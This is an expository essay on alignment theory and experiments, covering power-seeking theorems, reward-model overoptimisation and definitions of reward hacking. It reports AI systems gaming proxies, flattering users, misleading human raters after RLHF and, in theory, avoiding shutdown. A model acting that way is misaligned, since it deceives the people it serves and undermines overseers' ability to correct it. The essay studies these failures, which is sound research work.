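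*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) objects more generally to preferences as a target for AI systems. One concern is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning they can't be put on a common scale. Suppose somebody can't rank a career as a nurse against one as a violinist. If she valued them equally, a slightly higher salary for the nurse would settle the matter. If it doesn't, then neither career is better and they aren't equal either. No single number for each career can represent this, but a program that fits noisy rationality to her hesitation will still produce two numbers.

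Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated. A standard for assistants might require them to stop when told to, without estimating whether the user really wants that. Such a rule is close to Carey's hard-coded shutdown and would need the same protection against a system that finds a way around the switch. It also gives up the main attraction of the off-switch game, in which the robot obeys because it is trying to help, so nobody has to write a separate rule.

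## Theorems about AI risk whose conclusions depend on their definitions

The theorems about learning a person's values concern a single technique, but other theorems support much broader claims, such as that most machine learning is safe or that intelligent agents tend to seek power. Proving such a claim requires defining "safe" or "tend", and the definition can largely determine the conclusion. Two papers published five years apart reached opposite conclusions about machine learning in general. One defined misalignment so narrowly that training on a fixed set of data can't produce it, and the other defined safety so strictly that almost nothing could qualify.

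### A proof that most machine learning is safe

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) objected to the usual definition of the alignment problem. As they understood it, a reward function is aligned only if every policy that maximises it avoids catastrophe. Suppose a company deploys millions of self-driving cars that work exactly as intended, professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. The cars are misaligned by this definition, although any labour-saving machine could have had the same effect. They argued that a definition is useless if it makes every technology unsafe.

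They therefore divided misalignment into strategic misalignment, in which the system changes the world during training to earn more reward, and agnostic misalignment, in which harm follows later from using the finished system. They excluded agnostic misalignment from the problem on the grounds that side effects and misuse can happen with any technology.

The formal version uses a verifier, a function that assigns 1 to a sequence of world states if the sequence is acceptable and 0 if it is catastrophic. A learner counts as non-strategic if it trains in a separate environment, such as a simulator, and its final policy produces acceptable sequences there with probability at least 1 − δ. The main theorem is that every method that learns from a fixed collection of data is non-strategic, including image classifiers trained on labelled pictures and language models trained to predict missing words.

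The proof is short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct an environment in which each state is a training example drawn at random from the data, consisting of an input x and its correct answer y. The program responds to x with an output, but the output does not affect which examples are drawn. The verifier examines only the states, so it receives the same sequence whatever the program does, and that sequence is acceptable if the original data were.

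A program might read 1,000 medical scans, of which 10 show a tumour, and report that every patient is healthy. The verifier receives the scans and the correct diagnoses but not the program's reports, so it approves the program. It would also approve a program trained to give a wrong answer every time.

The theorem depends on how Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the verifier before the proof begins. They make it a function of states alone and remark that this loses no generality. This is reasonable in most environments, because actions leave traces in later states. A car that brakes, for example, ends up in a different place. But in the environment they construct for the proof, actions leave no trace. One could add the program's output to the state, but then the verifier would receive the false reports and the theorem would fail.

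The theorem establishes that a program learning from fixed data, unlike one learning through interaction, has no opportunity to manipulate the world while it learns. But the paper calls such methods "safe", and a hospital that took the word in its ordinary sense would be badly misled about the program that misses every tumour.

The paper also warns about chatbots, and the warning has held up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagined a company that trains a chatbot on web text, releases it to hundreds of millions of people, and continues to train it by reinforcement learning on their conversations. Even a reward for making people happy could teach the chatbot to manipulate them into a carefree life in which they gradually became less intelligent, and a generation might pass before anybody noticed. The researchers considered reinforcement learning in the real world categorically unsafe and pointed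 out that the technology of 2020 was sufficient for it.

Developers later trained chatbots by reinforcement learning, commonly on people's judgements of their answers. According to *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), these models still tend to put a user's approval ahead of the truth. So the distinction between fixed data and feedback from people was useful, even if the label "safe" was not.

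For reinforcement learning inside a simulator, the 2020 paper offers a test that assumes a person can recognise every catastrophic sequence. She checks a random sample of ln(1/ν)/δ sequences, where δ is the largest acceptable fraction of catastrophic sequences and ν is the acceptable chance of being fooled. If δ = 0.01 and ν = 0.05, she needs 300 acceptable sequences, because 300 in a row would occur less than 5% of the time if more than 1% of all sequences were catastrophic. But she could fail to recognise a catastrophe. In the chatbot example, if the simulator has no variable for people's intelligence, she sees only happy users. The paper leaves open when a person can recognise every catastrophic sequence.

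### A proof that no AI system can be safe

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) concludes that no AI system could ever qualify as safety-critical in the engineering sense. This follows from how the paper characterises the two terms: safety-critical engineering requires a complete list of the ways a system can fail, and AI is a technology for domains where nobody can make such a list.

Few people use the words that way. A neural network that does one narrow job is AI in the ordinary sense, and Yao acknowledges that researchers have had promising results in verifying properties of such networks. One of the paper's three suggested ways forward is to limit what AI systems can do so that verification stays feasible, which assumes that some AI systems can be verified.

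The paper calls its central argument the Enumeration Paradox. It argues that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task. To teach a program a safety rule, they would need examples from every relevant context, and producing those would require the complete rule. But people can often judge an example without being able to state a rule. Most of us can recognise a friend in a photograph without being able to explain how, and if the paradox were sound, nobody could train a program to recognise faces. The argument supports only the weaker claim that a finite set of examples won't cover every situation.

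Yao then presents five mathematical arguments as confirmation. One counts the possible policies. Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 combinations, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions of them. The theorem assumes that exactly one of these functions is safe, which makes the safe share 1 in 65,536. With ten inputs, it is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. But if safety only rules out answering "yes" for three of the 16 combinations, 8,192 functions are safe, or one in eight. Training also doesn't choose functions at random. The function that performs a useful task perfectly is just as rare by this count, yet programs learn to perform many tasks well.

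Another argument is that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that they fill no volume in the space of a network's possible settings, as a line fills no volume in a room. One version assumes this as an axiom. A separate attempted proof, for a common type of neural network, contradicts itself. In that proof, each policy has a safety margin that varies continuously with the settings, and a policy is safe if its margin is at least ε. So if ε is 5 and some policy has a margin of 10, every policy with sufficiently similar settings has a margin above 5. The safe policies therefore fill a region with positive volume, but the proof includes the claim that an arbitrarily small change could push the margin below 5.

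The paper extends the result to systems that may make occasional errors, but the proof reverses an inclusion. For example, it requires the policies with an error rate of at most 2% to be a subset of those with an error rate of at most 1%. The paper's own simulation also conflicts with the extended result. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%. If the set of such policies had measure zero, as the extended result implies, the simulation should have found none.

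The result about verification is sounder. Given any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, Yao constructs a policy that acts unsafely exactly when the formula is false. Proving that the policy is always safe therefore proves that the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. However, the proof covers only permitted error rates below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao says that high-stakes systems need an error rate of about one in a billion, and that this is in the intractable range for complex systems. But 2⁻ᵐ is already slightly less than one in a billion at m = 30, and it is about 10⁻³⁰ at m = 100, so the theorem doesn't cover the one-in-a-billion rate for more complex systems.

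The theorem also applies to a verifier who must handle any possible policy. But designers can choose a system that is easy to check, as Steinhardt said about Rice's theorem in the debate over self-modifying AI. The paper recommends limiting capability, accepting some risk or finding new methods, and people could reasonably consider all of these without believing that safety is impossible.

### Counting the goals that favour power

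Some definitions are much more natural but still determine how widely a theorem applies. Several researchers had speculated that intelligent agents would seek resources and power whatever their goals, because these help with almost anything. Others replied that an AI system needn't have such human-like instincts. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalized the dispute.

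The power-seeking results in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), depend on three choices of definition. The thesis describes optimal policies, which earn as much reward as possible, as a reasonable formalisation of "highly intelligent agents". It defines "tend to" so that optimal policies tend to take an action if that action is optimal for most reward functions. Its definition of seeking power includes keeping a range of options available.

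Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one outcome, and the right path lets the agent choose between two others. Give each of the three outcomes a reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has the same chance of being the best. Two of them are on the right, so

$$P(\text{the optimal policy goes right})=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

With n outcomes on the right, the probability that going right is optimal is n/(n + 1), or 99% for n = 99. If going left means being shut down and going right means staying on with many possible futures, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in this model.

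The theorems compare each reward function with its rearrangements, so they don't need random rewards. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, four of which put the 3 on the right. Turner and colleagues proved that certain symmetries of an environment are enough for most reward functions to favour keeping options open, and that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries. In a simple example, they showed that at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function make it optimal to avoid a particular state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later raised this bound to three quarters. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

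These are proportions of possible reward functions, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. If they put the highest reward on the left nine times in ten, the optimal policy goes left nine times in ten.

The proportions also depend on what counts as an outcome. Suppose that after going left, the agent can press one of two buttons that do nothing. If rewards depend only on where the agent ends up, the probability that the optimal policy goes right is still 2/3. If they depend on the agent's whole history, including which button it pressed, there are two possible histories on each side and the probability falls to 1/2. Turner has acknowledged that his theorems may not carry over to goals defined over whole histories. He expected most goals that people specify to have a simpler structure, such as rewards that accumulate over time, and thought this would favour power. The counting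 argument doesn't prove this, though it is plausible.

### Optimal agents and trained agents

The gap between optimal and trained policies caused more problems. A program might toss a coin the first time it reaches the fork, then repeat whichever choice earned it some reward. If all rewards are positive, it has a 50% chance of going right, regardless of which direction earns more. Training can leave a program with habits like this because it reinforces what the program happened to try.

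In an online exchange with Turner, a fellow researcher argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computing power, so it resembles a cheat sheet more than a skill. He said a person can know almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft and still be confident that a program that plays it well won't take over the world. He thought that studying optimal policies could worsen people's understanding of real agents.

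Turner answered that a researcher should first solve an easier version of a problem and then ask which differences from reality matter. He also thought the conclusion didn't require a perfect agent, because if people can see that most goals go better when the agent stays on, a highly capable agent can see it too. The critic replied that the goals an agent learns may differ greatly from the reward functions used to train it. For example, training might produce agents that follow rules far more often than agents that plan for distant outcomes.

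Turner later conceded that the critic had been right about optimal policies. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to make plans, rather than the reward function used to train it. The paper had warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that it didn't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, but one reader complained that its title could still suggest otherwise.

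In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner also cited the paper as a reason to think that maximising an objective is the wrong frame for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. On this reading, the theorems are an argument against one way of designing agents, and not necessarily a prediction about all agents.

Turner's essay *Dreams of AI alignment* attributes part of the confusion to names. "Reward" suggests something that a trained system wants, but in training it is a signal that adjusts the system. He also lists "optimal" and "power-seeking" as misleading terms. Without those words, the result in the fork example is that the largest of three random numbers is more likely to be in a group of two than to be the one left over. This is true and may matter a great deal, but the plain wording makes the reader ask how it applies to a particular AI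 system. Turner estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such word games.

Some commenters thought Turner had gone too far. One agreed that some people reason badly about reinforcement learning, but claimed to be able to say that its purpose is to "maximise reward" without being confused. This commenter suggested criticising faulty arguments instead of vocabulary. Another accepted that the terms were suggestive but denied Turner's claim that much of the case for AI accident risk rests on them. A third expected competition to push people to build systems that pursue goals, whatever today's systems are like, so theories about such systems would eventually be needed. Turner agreed that AI systems could become autonomous planners, but doubted that they would have the specific internal structure the older theories assume, such as a single objective that governs every choice.

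*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* addresses the gap mathematically by dropping the assumption of optimality. It considers decision procedures that range from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. Roughly speaking, it calls a procedure retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it towards other outcomes, and it shows that this is enough to produce the tendency to seek power. The program with the coin isn't retargetable by its rewards, since rearranging them doesn't change which way it goes. But an agent that heads for the best outcome 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin goes right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 63%, which is almost as often as the optimal agent.

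This answers the objection about optimality, but it still counts possible parameter settings without showing which of them training selects. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later took up that question. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training, and proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, it will probably avoid shutdown when it has to choose in a new situation. Their result is closer to real training, but whether it applies depends on how training selects among those goals, which is partly an empirical matter.

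### Many requirements instead of one objective

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who proved the 2020 theorem with a third researcher, have since adopted a much broader definition. Their *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines an alignment problem as any gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. A car that learns only from recordings of human drivers can be misaligned under this definition, although the 2020 definition classed it as non-strategic, and so "safe", because it learned from fixed data.

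One example is a car that gets better at imitating people and more dangerous at the same time. Suppose 99.9% of the recordings of human driving show ordinary driving and 0.1% show rare hazards. Model A has an average loss, or error, of 0.10 in ordinary driving and 0.50 in hazards. Model B's average losses are 0.11 and 0.01. Over all the recordings, A's average loss is about 0.100 and B's is about 0.110, so a developer who looks only at the overall average will choose A, even though it handles hazards much worse.

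Other theorems specify when a system can exploit a single proxy, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single proxy with a distribution 𝒯 over many requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution 𝒟 of situations, and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. The aim is to find a model h that minimises

$$P_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\left[E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\right],$$

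which is the probability that h fails a randomly chosen requirement. In the example, let the thresholds be 0.12 for ordinary driving and 0.02 for hazards, and let both requirements be equally likely. Model A fails one of the two and scores 0.5, while B passes both and scores 0. Imitating ordinary driving even more closely wouldn't help A, because a requirement gives no credit for doing better than its threshold.

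Alignment then becomes a question of generalisation, of whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the same distribution. Developers can test this for a finished system. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and developers want to detect a system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements. If they draw 120 new requirements at random and test 35 examples of each, such a system has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This takes only 4,200 examples, however large or complicated the system is.

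Training a system to meet the requirements takes stronger assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua train a series of models, increasing the weight of any requirement that the models keep failing, and then pick one at random each time the system is used. This method provably meets all the training requirements if a single model could meet nearly every possible requirement by a margin, and if ordinary training reliably finds a good model for every set of weights. The guarantee covers average performance over the random choice, so an individual model may fail. The paper doesn't prove in general that success on the training requirements extends to new ones.

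All of these guarantees are relative to 𝒯, which somebody has to choose. In an example from the 2020 paper, cars get a reward for avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and moving smoothly. One day they all stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off, because empty cars can earn the reward without interruption. If no requirement in 𝒯 mentions carrying passengers, these cars could pass all 120 tests. The probabilities of the requirements matter too. If 99% of the requirements concern comfort and 1% concern pedestrians, a car that endangers pedestrians can score 0.01, the same as a car that fails 1% of all the requirements, each of them about comfort.

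Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say in their abstract that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open challenge. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but worry it might share blind spots with the system under test. The unsolved part of the problem has its own symbol in their formula, so a reader can at least see what a guarantee leaves out. In the 2020 theorem, the corresponding choice was hidden in what the verifier could observe.

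### A theory that makes predictions

*Epistemic Traps* attributes the problem to an AI system's model of the world. Xu and colleagues borrow Berk–Nash rationalisability from economics, where it describes agents who choose sensibly using a model that can't be quite right. The agent has a limited set of possible world models. It adopts those that best fit the data its own actions produce, then takes whichever action looks best under them. It can keep taking an action indefinitely if that action produces data that justify it.

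Suppose a chatbot can either agree with a mistaken user or correct him, and none of its available world models distinguishes approval from accuracy. If users approve of 80% of the answers that agree with them, the chatbot will infer that 80% of those answers were accurate. It will keep agreeing, and the approval it receives will keep confirming that inference. More data of the same kind won't correct the error, because the chatbot can't represent the possibility that approval and accuracy differ.

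Xu and colleagues call failures such as flattery, fabrication and deception "structural necessities", but they are necessary only for a system with the blind spot that the theory assumes. A theorist with enough freedom to choose the blind spot could make almost any behaviour look rational, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could reconcile any behaviour with any reward function by choosing a suitable planner. The theory therefore needs a prediction that could turn out to be false.

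The theory does predict which combinations of rewards lead to safe behaviour, stable misbehaviour or endless switching between the two. Xu and colleagues tested six families of language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Safe behaviour appeared only within narrow ranges of rewards, as the theory predicts. This is evidence that larger rewards alone may not fix the misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence that the models hold the mistaken beliefs that the theory attributes to them, since a system that merely repeats whatever earned approval might behave in much the same way.

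The difference matters because Xu and colleagues want developers to design a system's beliefs so that unsafe actions never look best to it, which will help only if such beliefs drive the behaviour. An experimenter could test whether they do by changing what a system can represent while keeping its feedback the same.

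## Experiments on optimising a proxy for human approval

The harm a flawed proxy does depends partly on how hard someone optimises it, and experimenters can vary this while holding everything else fixed. The proxy they have studied most closely is the reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train chatbots with reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and people can't judge every answer a chatbot produces during training.

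In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward modelling as a general way to make AI systems act on their users' intentions. They assumed that a system can learn those intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate a result than to produce one. They set aside the question of whose preferences the system should learn.

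### From comparisons to a score

In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. They said which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied a similar procedure to summaries of Reddit posts, in three steps that developers can repeat:

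1. People look at pairs of summaries and pick the better one in each pair.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the program that writes the summaries so that the reward model scores them highly.

The second step needs an assumption about how quality leads to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

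$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

This is the noisy-rationality formula for a choice between two options. If A scores 2 points more than B, it predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The network learns by maximum likelihood, so its penalty for each comparison is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.13 if the network scored the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scored the chosen answer 2 points lower.

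*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, lists four assumptions behind the formula: a single number captures the quality of an answer, only the difference between two scores matters, preferences are never circular, and it makes no difference who is judging. The handbook adds that people often violate these assumptions.

For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then under the formula they must choose A over C 88% of the time. But A might be more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C more polite than A. If a different quality decides each comparison, people may prefer C to A, and no set of scores can represent all three preferences.

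Disagreement between raters causes another problem. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each pair then splits the raters evenly, so the reward model gives all three answers the same score, as it would if the raters had no preference. If each rater compares only one pair, the data don't distinguish the two cases either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't in general identify groups with different preferences, and that identifying them requires raters to rank at least three answers at a time.

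The scores also reflect quality only if the raters notice everything relevant. A rater who approves a program without noticing its bug trains the reward model to give similar programs high scores.

### A model in place of the human judges

Researchers had often seen answers get worse when they optimised a reward model too hard, but measuring this carefully would have taken more human judgements than they could afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.

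The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained proxy models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and all were smaller than the gold model. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

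One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling they used the formula

$$D_{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

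With d as the square root of this divergence, the average gold score, relative to the original model's, closely followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(a-bd).$$

The coefficient a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how soon the gains turn into losses. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, true quality peaks at d = 2, where R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. It falls back to zero at d = 4, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than the original model's ordinary ones. The peak comes at n ≈ 147 answers and the return to zero at n ≈ 24 million. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

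Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, where d is about 2.4, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards to all the data. For reinforcement learning, they found that d(a − b ln d) fitted better, with different coefficients, although this formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

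Proxies did better when they were larger or trained on more data, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. Developers often add a penalty for diverging from the original model. In this experiment, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't measurably improve the quality achieved at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

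The fall in quality also counts against a simple formal model of a flawed proxy. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. The highest-scoring answers are therefore worse than their scores suggest, but choosing answers with even higher scores still improves true quality on average. A developer who relied on this model would conclude that too much optimisation wastes computing time but doesn't reduce quality.

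Since the gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must be happening, and thought the main cause was that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

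### What the gold model leaves out

Treating the gold model as the truth lowered the cost of measurement, but it left out the error that arises when real raters choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They considered leaving out this kind of error the main limitation of their work. They also noted that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the results might not carry over to human judges, and that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

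*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how often real people misjudge a model's answers. Subjects usually had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their judgements with an answer key. After training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure described above, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Gao and colleagues' design couldn't have detected this, because it counts any answer that satisfies the gold model as correct.

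Experiments with human judges are still rare. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation used artificial judges because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to guide training. The paper's own more realistic test used GPT-4o, a commercial language model, in place of people.

### Which results have held up

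This rise and fall in quality has appeared in many other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality still declined when training went too far, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not mean much. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same problem for reinforcement learning, direct training and the selection of answers after training.

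*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as methods such as best-of-n sampling optimise a proxy more strongly. Quality can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall before it rises. A developer therefore can't assume that quality will peak after an early improvement, or that further optimisation is useless after an early decline.

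Using several reward models together reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, and it takes more computation. Developers also cannot solve the problem simply by picking the reward model that best predicts people's choices. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce different policies.

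Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the result depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and tested it in a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

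Their theory treats the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It says that the improvement from M comparisons and a divergence of at most K can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, this is the familiar growth with d. When it is the larger one, more optimisation can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Returns to data are also very low. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 40%.

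In the experiment, the best gold score for each amount of data followed a straight line in √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this line accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln M and 57.1% for a line in M. The two logarithmic rules therefore fit the smallest proxy almost equally well, but the square-root rule fit the larger proxies better. The trend also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the gold model's judgements.

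The theory explains why quality stops rising better than it explains why quality then falls. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy in their proof, which scores each answer at its expected true quality given the comparisons. Optimising harder for such a proxy can't reduce quality on average, so the fall must come from the ways trained networks differ from this ideal. Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work to run tests with human preferences and with policies that training actually changes.

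### A definition that almost no proxy meets

Researchers often call this kind of failure reward hacking, and some have tried to define it precisely enough to prove when a proxy is safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still rate two policies as equal when the true reward does not, or the reverse.

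They illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1, but the proxy gives 0 for the kitchen. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. It ranks a clean attic above a clean kitchen, though the two are equally good, but it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the proxy also gives 0 for the bedroom, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which makes it hackable.

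If the robot can toss a coin, one possible policy is to clean the attic with probability 1/2 and otherwise do nothing. Its proxy reward and true reward both average 0.5. Another policy is to always clean the kitchen, which earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The coin toss has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward, so even the better of the two proxies is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something similar happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If policies can be random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. The argument is easiest to follow with mixtures, which choose at random, at the start, between the best policy and the worst one. Suppose the true reward rates some policy as highly as a mixture that picks the best policy 60% of the time,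 while the proxy rates it only as highly as a 40% mixture. The proxy then rates the 50% mixture above that policy, although the true reward rates it below. This can be ruled out only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which means the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, nor does considering only policies with little randomness. But for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

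Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". This is too strong as practical advice. The proxies that Gao and colleagues trained in their experiments were hackable, but moderate optimisation against them improved the answers. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, even a pair that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues called the definition "arguably too strict" and said that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking.

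### A definition that leads to a training method

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers usually imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a proxy that tracks the real goal under it. In a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers, the goal is to reduce total commuting time. Average speed is a sensible proxy, since commutes are shorter when human drivers move faster. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed block the ramps onto the motorway, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

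Under their definition, a reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The two rewards may disagree completely about behaviour the base policy never shows.

This leads to a guarantee. Let J(π, R) be the average reward that policy π earns under reward function R. Let R̃ be the proxy, b the base policy, and each σ the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Then

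$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(b,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the situations and actions of the new policy differ from those of the base policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.41)/0.8, or about 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may fall.

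Since the true reward is unknown, the training method maximises the right-hand side instead. In effect, it subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward, and the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker.

The penalty that developers commonly use for chatbots is the KL divergence between the two policies' actions. The new penalty also compares the situations the policies reach, which matters when small differences in their actions accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin each time. Each action looked almost normal, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

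The χ² measure also penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose a policy does something 10% of the time. If the base policy does it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.14 and χ² is 0.82. If the base policy does it 0.01% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.60, but χ² is almost 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in the traffic and diabetes simulations and in three other environments. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy for choosing lockdown rules ignored the political damage they caused. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. For a chatbot, they followed Gao and colleagues and used a large reward model to provide the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows each method's median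 true reward over five training runs at its best penalty strength, and higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
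| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

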